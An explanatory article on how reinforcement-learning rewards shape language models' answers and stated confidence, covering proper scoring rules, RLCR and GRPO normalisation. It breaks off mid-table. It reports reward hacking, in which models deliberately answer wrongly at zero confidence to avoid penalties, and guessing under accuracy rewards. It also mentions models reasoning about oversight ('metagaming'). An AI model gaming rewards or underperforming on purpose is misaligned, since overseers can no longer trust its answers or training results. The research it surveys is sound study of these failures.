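# When Reward Incentives Fail to Remove Systematic Errors in Trained Models

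## How models are rewarded for accurate answers and accurate confidence

A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. When asked a question, it writes an answer and, if the prompt requests one, a probability that the answer is correct. Developers can score both during training by checking the answer against a known solution and comparing the probability with how often answers given that probability are correct. A repeated error lowers the score each time, so enough training should remove it, and often does. But some errors persist even when the reward is highest for correct answers and accurate probabilities. The reasons vary, and only some involve the reward. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how a reward changes a model, which scores favour an accurate probability, and how a systematic error differs from noise.

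### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Training starts with pretraining. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes this as learning to predict what comes next after the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum conversation. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the piece that actually followed. The model therefore gets a lot of practice estimating how likely a piece of text is to come next, which is different from estimating how likely a claim is to be true.

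Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards and doesn't require text to imitate. The model samples its own responses, a program scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. For each question, the model received news from before a cutoff date and wrote eight separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. The training program scored each probability against what later happened, then subtracted the group's average score. The difference is the advantage, which sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces a response. Their algorithm is a variant of GRPO,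 a widely used method that compares responses within a group, but it omits the standard version's rescaling of the advantages.

Suppose a model samples only four forecasts for an event, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. If the penalty is the squared distance from 1, the penalties are 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. Subtracting each from their average of 0.30 gives advantages of −0.34, −0.06, +0.14 and +0.26. Training then makes the reasoning that led to 80% more likely and the reasoning that led to 20% less likely. If the event had not happened, the order of the advantages would be reversed. Each event therefore pushes the forecasts toward 0% or 100%, and the model learns a moderate probability only when the pushes from many similar questions balance.

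The reward goes to the algorithm that changes the model's parameters, and the model itself does not need to receive it. The essay *Models don't get reward* compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. After enough generations, the dogs sit on command, though none was ever given a treat. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the related point that reward shapes a network's habits without becoming the network's goal.

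Reward-based training does not distinguish between two behaviours that earn the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in which trainers rewarded a video-game agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and it still did so when experimenters moved the coin to the left.

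The breeding analogy has limits. In a comment under *Models don't get reward*, a reader points out that training changes one model in small steps rather than picking the best from a pool of finished models. Training therefore favours solutions whose near neighbours also score well, and the responses available for scoring change as the model changes. A model may also know about its grading, though selection works whether or not it does. OpenAI has reported a rise in what it calls metagaming, in which models reason about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task describes.

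### Scoring the answer

The simplest reward in use is the accuracy reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe the objective of training with it as maximizing the average reward over the questions in the dataset and the responses the model samples. For one question, that average is the chance that a sampled answer is correct.

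*SanSi* (2026), a paper on a model that distributes probability over a set of options, states that an accuracy reward "trains the answer, not the probability". If the evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance, a model that samples A and B in those proportions is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that always answers A is right with probability 0.60. The reward therefore favours always answering A. This is the correct policy for someone who has to pick one answer, but the model's samples no longer reflect B's 40% chance of being right.

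The accuracy reward does not depend on the confidence a model states. An answer receives the same 1 or 0 whether the model writes "I am 95% sure" or "I am 55% sure". Damani and colleagues add that a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, and that a wrong answer receives no less than declining to answer. Training a model to state accurate confidence therefore requires scoring the confidence as well.

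### Scoring the probability

Meteorologists met this problem first. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that under many scoring systems a weather forecaster did better by "playing the system" than by stating what he thought would happen. He proposed a squared penalty, now called the Brier score. For yes-or-no events, it is usually written as (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Brier's original version added the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice the modern ones.

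Why this penalty cannot be gamed takes three lines of algebra. Let p be the true probability that an answer is correct, and q the probability the model states. With probability p the answer is correct and the penalty is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it is wrong and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q².

Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

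The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so the model cannot change it by stating a different confidence. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. If an answer is correct with probability 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 70%, 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25 for 90%, and 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30 for 100%.

Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain whether an answer is right, even after the answer is written and its correctness is fixed. One can read p, the true probability that the answer is correct, as the fraction of correct answers among all the cases that look the same to the model.

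A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper if no report has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Some plausible scores are not proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between q and y instead of the squared difference, the expected penalty for p = 0.7 is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. It falls as q rises, from 0.42 at a stated 70% to 0.30 at a stated 100%. Training on that penalty would teach a model to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

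The other proper rule in common use is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A correct answer scores log q and a wrong one scores log(1 − q). Higher is better, though Waghmare and Ziegel reverse the sign and minimise the score. With p = 0.7 and natural logarithms, the expected log score is −0.61 at a stated 70%, −0.76 at 90% and −1.39 at 99%. At 100% it is minus infinity, because a wrong answer given with certainty scores log 0. In practice developers cap the penalty. Turtel and colleagues clipped all forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which made the worst possible log score about −6.9.

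Pretraining already uses the log score, because predicting the next piece of text is an instance of maximum likelihood estimation, which Waghmare and Ziegel note is the same as finding the parameters with the best average log score. They also show that the split found above for the Brier score holds for any proper rule. The expected score is an entropy, which depends only on the true probabilities, plus a divergence, which measures how far the reported probabilities are from the true ones. For the Brier score, the entropy is p(1 − p) and the divergence is (q − p)².

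A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster that reports the true probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a forecaster. Waghmare and Ziegel also observe that two proper rules may rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

### Calibration, discrimination and Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score combines two qualities, and a model can have one without the other. One is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the claims a calibrated model makes with 70% confidence are true. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, commonly ten, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the fraction correct. The ECE is the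 average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

The other quality is discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to correct answers than to incorrect ones. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order matters, so a model that halves all its confidences keeps the same AUROC. In 85 rain forecasts tabulated by Brier, the forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but their high probabilities were far too high. Rain fell on 7% of the occasions when they gave a probability below 20%, and on 50% of those when they gave 80% or more.

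In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the Brier score accordingly:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert gives a short derivation that compares three sets of forecasts. The first is the forecasts as issued. The second recalibrates them by replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed when the forecaster stated it. The third gives the overall base rate every time. Reliability is the improvement in Brier score from the issued forecasts to the recalibrated ones, so despite the name, a large value is bad. Resolution is the improvement from the base-rate forecasts to the recalibrated ones. Uncertainty is the Brier score of the base-rate forecasts, which equals b(1 − b) for a base rate b.

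Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It states 90% confidence on 50 of the questions and gets 70% of those right. On the other 50, it states 60% confidence and gets 50% right. The table compares this model with a recalibrated version of it and with a model that states 60% confidence on every question.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | ECE | AUROC |
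|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one half, 60% on the other | 0.255 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 60% on everything | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70% on one half, 50% on the other | 0.230 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.60 |

The model that always states the base rate has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. It still has a better Brier score than the overconfident model, whose overconfidence worsens the score more than its discrimination improves it. Recalibration can remove the loss from overconfidence without retraining the model, by adjusting its stated confidence with a function fitted to questions with known answers. It cannot raise resolution, because changing the confidence assigned to two groups of answers does not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Siegert warns that with nearly as many bins as forecasts,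 the observed frequencies fit chance variation and the estimates become inaccurate.

Brier's original paper includes an example of the base-rate case. It rained on 3 of 10 days, so a forecaster who said 30% every day would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, which is double today's, or 0.21 on today's. Saying 20% every day would have scored 0.44, or 0.22 on today's scale. This matches the formula, since 0.22 is 0.21 plus the square of the 0.1 error. The forecasts he was grading scored 0.19 on his scale, less than half the base-rate score, so they carried information about which days would be wet.

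A constant forecast is also a useful baseline for language models. In the study by Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the held-out questions resolved to yes, so a constant forecast of 28.5% would have a Brier score of 0.204 and an ECE of zero. Before any forecasting training, GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.186, an ECE of 0.110 and an AUROC of 0.72. The constant forecast would therefore be better by ECE alone. The model's Brier score is only 0.018 better, because its miscalibration offsets part of the benefit of its resolution.

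### Systematic error and noise

Sampling makes a language model's answers vary, so one wrong number is weak evidence of anything. A systematic error keeps its direction when one repeats the measurement: ask again, and the stated confidence is again too high. Noise falls now on one side and now on the other. The Brier formula extends to cover both. If the stated probability varies from sample to sample with average m and variance v, the expected penalty is

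p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + v.

If an event has a probability of 0.7 and a model's forecasts average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the model's expected Brier score is 0.2525. Of this, 0.21 comes from the randomness of the outcome, 0.04 from the model's bias and 0.0025 from the variance of its forecasts. Averaging many forecasts removes the variance but leaves the bias. Turtel and colleagues therefore suggest that a noisy forecaster with little bias may suit users who can pool repeated forecasts, and a steadier one may suit users who act on a single forecast.

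Researchers choose what to repeat when they measure a model's errors, and the result can depend on that choice. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) repeats the sampling and reports the share of a model's error that is variance, from 0 when the model never departs from its average behaviour to 1 when every error is inconsistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that this share can mislead when computed for questions with one correct option. Whenever the model's most common answer is correct, the bias term vanishes and the share is close to 1, however rarely the model errs. A model that errs once in a hundred samples then looks as incoherent as a far more erratic one. Comparing the sizes of the bias and the variance is safer than comparing their ratio.

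*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models' probability judgements obey the law of total probability. Under this law, the probability of an event equals the average of its probabilities under each condition, weighted by how likely each condition is. The test also repeats some items in three different wordings. If the deviation from the law scatters around zero as the wording changes, the model is unstable, but if it stays away from zero under every wording, the judgements themselves are inconsistent.

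*SanSi* repeats the training with three random seeds to compare RL, using a reward that includes the stated probability, with ordinary supervised training. The difference in accuracy was +0.3, −0.9 and −0.3 percentage points, which looks like noise. The ECE was lower after RL all three times, by 0.006, 0.029 and 0.015. This is weak evidence of a systematic difference, since three differences that were each equally likely to be positive or negative would all have the same sign a quarter of the time.

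### Three classes of error

A **reward-fixable error** is a systematic error that disappears when developers change only the reward and hold the model, data, learning algorithm and compute fixed. An obvious candidate is a model's habit of writing "99%" beside every answer because its reward never depended on the number. Turtel and colleagues came close to changing only the reward when they trained with five different proper scoring rules and kept the starting model, data, optimiser, number of steps and number of samples the same. Compute still differed, because the condition with the longest outputs generated about seven times as many tokens (pieces of text) as the one with the shortest.

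A **training-fixable error** is one that changing the reward alone would not remove but some other change in training would, such as a different algorithm, more steps, a larger model or a wider range of questions. For example, if none of the eight responses sampled for a question contains the correct answer, no way of scoring them can reinforce it, and the developer has to get it into the sample some other way. An error that either kind of change would remove on its own counts as reward-fixable.

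An **irreducible error** remains after any training on the available information. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proves the general form of the identity above: given the information the predictor has, the expected squared error of any prediction is the outcome's variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome's mean. No predictor can get below that variance, which is p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no event with probability p.

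The floor depends on how much information the model has about each event. Suppose a model can't tell the questions in a set apart, and 70% of them resolve to yes. The floor is then 0.21. If each question came with a document that let the model sort the set into two equal halves, one resolving to yes 95% of the time and the other 45%, the floor would drop to the average of 0.0475 and 0.2475, or about 0.15. Search tools and new data can lower the floor because they add information like this, which a better reward on the old data cannot do.

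Irreducible error can also look systematic on a single question. If the evidence supports a forecast of 90% and the event doesn't happen, a well-trained model's forecast will be too high every time it is sampled. That forecast was still the best available if about nine in ten such questions resolve to yes, which can only be checked on a large set of similar questions.

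## Errors caused by the reward and removed by a better one

### Why the accuracy reward favours guessing

Under the accuracy reward, "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than "I don't know". *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked for someone's birthday and has no information about it. Guessing "September 10" is right one time in 365, so over thousands of such questions a model that guesses gets a higher score than one that declines to answer. Training on this reward therefore pushes a model toward answering every question, including those it has almost no chance of getting right.

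OpenAI also compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors. The two models differ in far more than their rewards, so the comparison shows how accuracy scoring can favor guessing but provides little evidence about what caused the guessing.

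In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace the errors to pretraining. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so one can use it as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid when its probability exceeds a cutoff. They prove that a pretrained model generates errors at least roughly twice as often as that classifier misjudges statements. Any such classifier will misjudge some statements about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from a person's name. For these facts, the rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. A reward can affect whether the model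 invents a birthday it doesn't know, though it can't supply the correct one.

Their remedy is an old idea from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. One chooses a threshold t, the confidence below which the model should abstain. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being correct then has the expected score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

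which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. A model with a 90% chance of being right expects 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 from answering. With a 60% chance it expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and does better to abstain, and at 75% it breaks even. The accuracy reward is the special case t = 0, where answering is never worse than abstaining. (An earlier preprint of the article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the published version.)

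Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tested this on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, each with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the prompt did not mention scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model about a penalty therefore seems to be less effective than training it on one.

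The proposal is open to several objections. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that abstains well under a stated penalty may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. Scoring answers as right, wrong or withheld also provides no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912". And the claim that leaderboards encourage models to keep guessing depends on how developers choose their models. Nobody retrained a model in the SimpleQA experiment, so it supports only the narrower claim that a different score would favour the safeguard.

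A model would normally express doubt in conversation by hedging, but hedges are currently a poor guide to whether its answers are right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the answers without a hedge, 40.2% were wrong, and hedging separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). When questions left out necessary context, such as whom or what they were about, only 5.7% of attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap. A reward for guessing would produce this pattern, but the study measured finished models and did not vary their training.

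### Output probabilities and stated confidence

A model can also look overconfident when nothing is wrong with its judgement. Suppose "yes" has a 60% chance of being the right answer to a question. As in the earlier example of answers A and B, a model trained with the accuracy reward learns to write "yes" almost every time. A researcher who checks the probability the network assigns to the word "yes" will find it close to 100%. Over many such questions, "yes" is right 60% of the time, so a calibration plot shows a gap of about 40 points.

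But the plot shows the probability that the model will say "yes", not the probability that "yes" is correct. Pretraining keeps the two fairly close because it uses the log score. A reward for picking the right answer removes that connection. The model can then always say "yes" without being certain, as a person can always bet on the favourite without being sure it will win. Asking the model how likely its answer is to be right is a way to check. If it writes "60%", it has no false belief for training to correct.

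Damani and colleagues measured both the answer probabilities and the stated confidence of a model trained with the accuracy reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average probability of the words in its answers had an ECE of 0.36, which they attribute to the model having settled on an answer during its reasoning, before writing it out. These probabilities were much too high but still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method compared. The confidence the same model stated in words had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. This stated confidence is an actual error, because it is presented as the chance that the answer is right but carries no information about it.

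### Adding the Brier score to the reward

In that run the model stated a confidence only at test time. Damani and colleagues made confidence part of what training scores. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the accuracy reward minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. At a stated confidence q, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong answer earns −q². If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is p minus the expected Brier score:

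p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, a model maximizes its expected reward for any given answer by stating its confidence honestly. Here that expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be correct. If one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 40% chance, honest confidence gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.16. Stating a different confidence cannot raise the 40% answer's expected reward above 0.16. Maximizing this reward therefore requires both accuracy and calibration, with no trade-off between them.

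To test this, they trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, with GRPO. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in the answer. One set of runs used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, a third with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither, so that low confidence was appropriate on many of them. Another set used 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with the accuracy reward, and a second model of the same size as a classifier to predict whether the first one's answers are correct. The mathematics results are averages over three test sets.

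| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE | Maths accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

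On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lost less than one point of accuracy. With the accuracy reward, the error rate, Brier score and ECE were all 0.37 and the AUROC was 0.50, the same results a model would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. A model with RLCR's accuracy that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.236, compared with RLCR's 0.21. Most of the improvement in the Brier score therefore came from removing uniform overconfidence, and a smaller part came from learning which answers to doubt. In mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate classifier was still better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones.

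RLCR changed both the reward and the prompt, which asked the model to analyze its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the accuracy-trained model the same analysis prompt, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. So the reward accounts for most of the gain, and this overconfidence is one of the clearest cases in the literature of an error that a better reward can fix. RLCR also helped on kinds of questions outside the training set, but ECE there was still 0.21.

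Lee and Lee (2026) found smaller gains in a later comparison, *RL-ARC*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the same mathematics collection and tested it on six benchmarks, including problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.40 to 0.22, and accuracy was 54.8%, against 56.9% with the accuracy reward. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.35 to 0.29, and accuracy was 52.1% against 59.5%. These figures don't contradict the original ones, because Lee and Lee were proposing a rival method and used harder tests. But the same reward can leave much of the miscalibration in place, and it can lower accuracy in practice even though it would not do so at the optimum.

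### When a proper scoring rule is the wrong reward

The accuracy term in RLCR's reward is essential. With the Brier score alone, a model that reports honest confidence in an answer with probability p of being correct earns −p(1 − p) on average. This is −0.24 for an answer that is 60% likely to be correct and 0 for one that is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by writing nonsense and reporting 0% confidence in it, which makes it perfectly calibrated but useless.

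Giving the Brier score too much weight has the same effect on hard questions only. If the reward is accuracy minus twice the Brier score, honest confidence earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model with an 80% chance on a question expects 0.48 from trying. With a 30% chance it expects −0.12 from its best answer, and 0 from a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and fail the hard ones on purpose.

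Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found this behaviour in practice and call it confidence reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a range of rewards on four datasets. Accuracy never exceeded 0.03% under the Brier score alone or the log score alone. On a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs missing, the doubled Brier term reduced accuracy proportionally more on harder questions. Compared with the accuracy reward, it lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions, from 42.5% to 23.2% on medium ones and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones, so the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on the easy questions and more than half on the hard ones. With RLCR's reward, accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the accuracy reward's at every level.

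The incentive did not always have this effect. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled term reduced accuracy to nearly zero even on the easiest third of the range, where the accuracy reward gave 53%. On BigMath, another mathematics set, however, accuracy on the hard problems was 31.9% with the doubled term and 32.3% with the accuracy reward, although at a success rate so far below one half, deliberate failure should have earned more reward. Tan and colleagues do not explain why training leads to deliberate failure in some cases and not others. A developer who sees no harm from a flawed reward on one dataset therefore has little evidence that it will be harmless on another.

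They also work out which rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer at stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence is optimal if there is a function h(c), negative everywhere, such that

f′(c) = (c − 1)h(c) and g′(c) = c × h(c),

where the prime marks the rate of change as c increases. The expected reward, pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c), then changes at the rate h(c)(c − p). This is positive while c is below p and negative once c is above p, so the reward peaks at c = p. The formulas also make the reward for correct answers rise with confidence and the reward for wrong answers fall.

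This condition makes the rule proper, and the Brier score satisfies it on its own. To rule out deliberate failure as well, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one as the stated confidence approaches zero. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), where f and g are the rewards for correct and wrong answers. This difference is smallest at p = 0, so if it is not negative there, the model always gains by making its answer more likely to be correct.

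To meet this condition, a reward must give a correct answer at zero confidence at least as much as a wrong one. The Brier score alone fails because it gives the correct answer −1 and the wrong one 0. The doubled term gives the same values, so it fails too. RLCR gives both answers 0 and passes with no margin. The log score fails because it gives a correct answer at zero confidence minus infinity, which no fixed bonus for correctness can offset. It meets the condition if confidence stays above 1/203, about 0.5%, and the log score is added to the accuracy reward with a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19. With that weight, Tan and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to that of the accuracy reward on all four datasets.

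Another way to prevent deliberate failure is to keep the reward from influencing the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a clipped log score and no accuracy term. The model first answered a trivia question. The training program then held the answer fixed and reinforced only the stated confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. The model could not gain reward by deliberately answering wrongly, because its answer was already part of the prompt when the scored step began. The stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.346 before training, which reduced it substantially. Such training does not improve the answers, so a developer who wants better answers as well as better calibration needs a separate stage or a combined reward.

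### The model that answered "Unknown"

RLCR's reward favours an honest guess over giving up, but only slightly when the question is hard. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.0025, while "Unknown" at 0% confidence earns 0. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, saw the effects of this small difference when they trained Qwen3-8B to forecast news events. Their dataset, OpenForesight, has about 52,000 questions with short free-form answers, such as the name of the person who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Because there is no fixed list of possible answers, even a good forecaster will often have low confidence in its best guess.

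One paper compared three rewards on 207 validation questions. The reward it calls the "Brier score" is RLCR's reward, which has an expected value of p² when the model honestly states its probability p of being correct. Its "accuracy + Brier" reward adds the accuracy reward again, for an expected value of p + p². With accuracy alone, the model's stated confidence was so poor that it would have scored better by saying 0% every time. With RLCR's reward, the model answered "Unknown" at almost zero confidence in about 40% of samples. With the extra accuracy term, it did so in about 4%, was more accurate, and scored equally well on the paper's Brier measure.

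The best policy under both p² and p + p² is to give the most likely answer with honest confidence, but the two differ in how much they reward a correct answer to a hard question. A correct answer at 5% confidence earns 0.0975 under RLCR's reward and 1.0975 with the extra term, so a lucky hit on a hard question is reinforced about eleven times as strongly. This explanation is Chandak and colleagues' hypothesis, but the drop from 40% to 4% fits it well. Whether "Unknown" counts as an error depends on the use. It plainly does for a forecaster whose job is to name a possibility nobody else has thought of, while a user who would rather hear nothing than a 5% guess loses little.

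### Training on a stated penalty

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives RLCR's reward from the penalty for wrong answers. Multiplying the scores at threshold t by 1 − t leaves the best policy unchanged and gives a correct answer 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. The model states a confidence q, and a program counts its answer as given if t is below q and as withheld if t is above q. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer scores q − q²/2 and a wrong one −q²/2. Doubling these gives 2q − q² and −q², which is RLCR's reward. A model that does well on this reward therefore does well on average across all the thresholds that users might choose.

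Training along these lines worked. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, abstaining at varying thresholds improved the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 on a log scale for Wu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, against 0.207 for GPT-5. They had first tried a more direct method, which failed. They wrote the threshold t into the prompt, drew a new one for each training question, and set the reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The model abstained about as often whatever threshold the prompt contained. It also abstained too much at t = 0, where a wrong answer carried no penalty. They attributed the failure to the difficulty of learning a consistent strategy from so many different thresholds.

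*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific cause. The standard version of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right four times. At t = 0.75 the scores are 1 and −3, with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. At t = 0.9 the scores are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. The larger penalty doesn't change the training signal. The size of the penalty can affect the signal only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

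Without the division, the advantages in this example are ±2 at t = 0.75 and ±5 at t = 0.9, so the model can learn the difference. He et al. also scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, and did so more as training went on, because a penalty that grows without limit makes training unstable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded strongly to the prompt, but its accuracy at the highest threshold was still below the required 90%.

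One experiment compared RLCR with stating the threshold, using an outside program to withhold RLCR's answers when its confidence fell below the threshold. Each method's score was averaged over all thresholds t, with 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one. RLCR scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 to 0.214), and stating the threshold scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 to 0.236). Neither way of using the penalty is clearly better, but stating the threshold has the practical advantage of requiring no outside program.

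The most informative runs changed one thing at a time. When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation, the model again abstained at nearly the same rate for every threshold. When they removed it and kept the original penalties at full size, the model learned to distinguish the thresholds, although its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. The reward that Wu and colleagues had used could therefore teach the behaviour they wanted, and the failure came from how GRPO turned that reward into advantages. This makes it a training-fixable error by the definitions used here.

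## Overconfidence introduced by the learning algorithm

GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the step that cancelled He and colleagues' penalties, can also make a model overconfident when it reports probabilities, even under a proper scoring rule.

### How the division changes the target

With the division, the advantage of a response is

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Subtracting the mean reward is harmless because, in a group of G responses, it only multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G and does not change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation is meant to put the rewards of different questions on a common scale. But a proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its true confidence by penalizing confident errors heavily, and the division removes much of that penalty.

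Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, the reward is the log score, and half of the group reports 70% while the other half reports 90%.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score of the 70% report | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.61 |
| Log score of the 90% report | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.76 |
| Advantage of the 90% report, not divided | +0.126 | −0.549 | −0.08 |
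| Group standard deviation | 0.126 | 0.549 | |
| Advantage of the 90% report, divided | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

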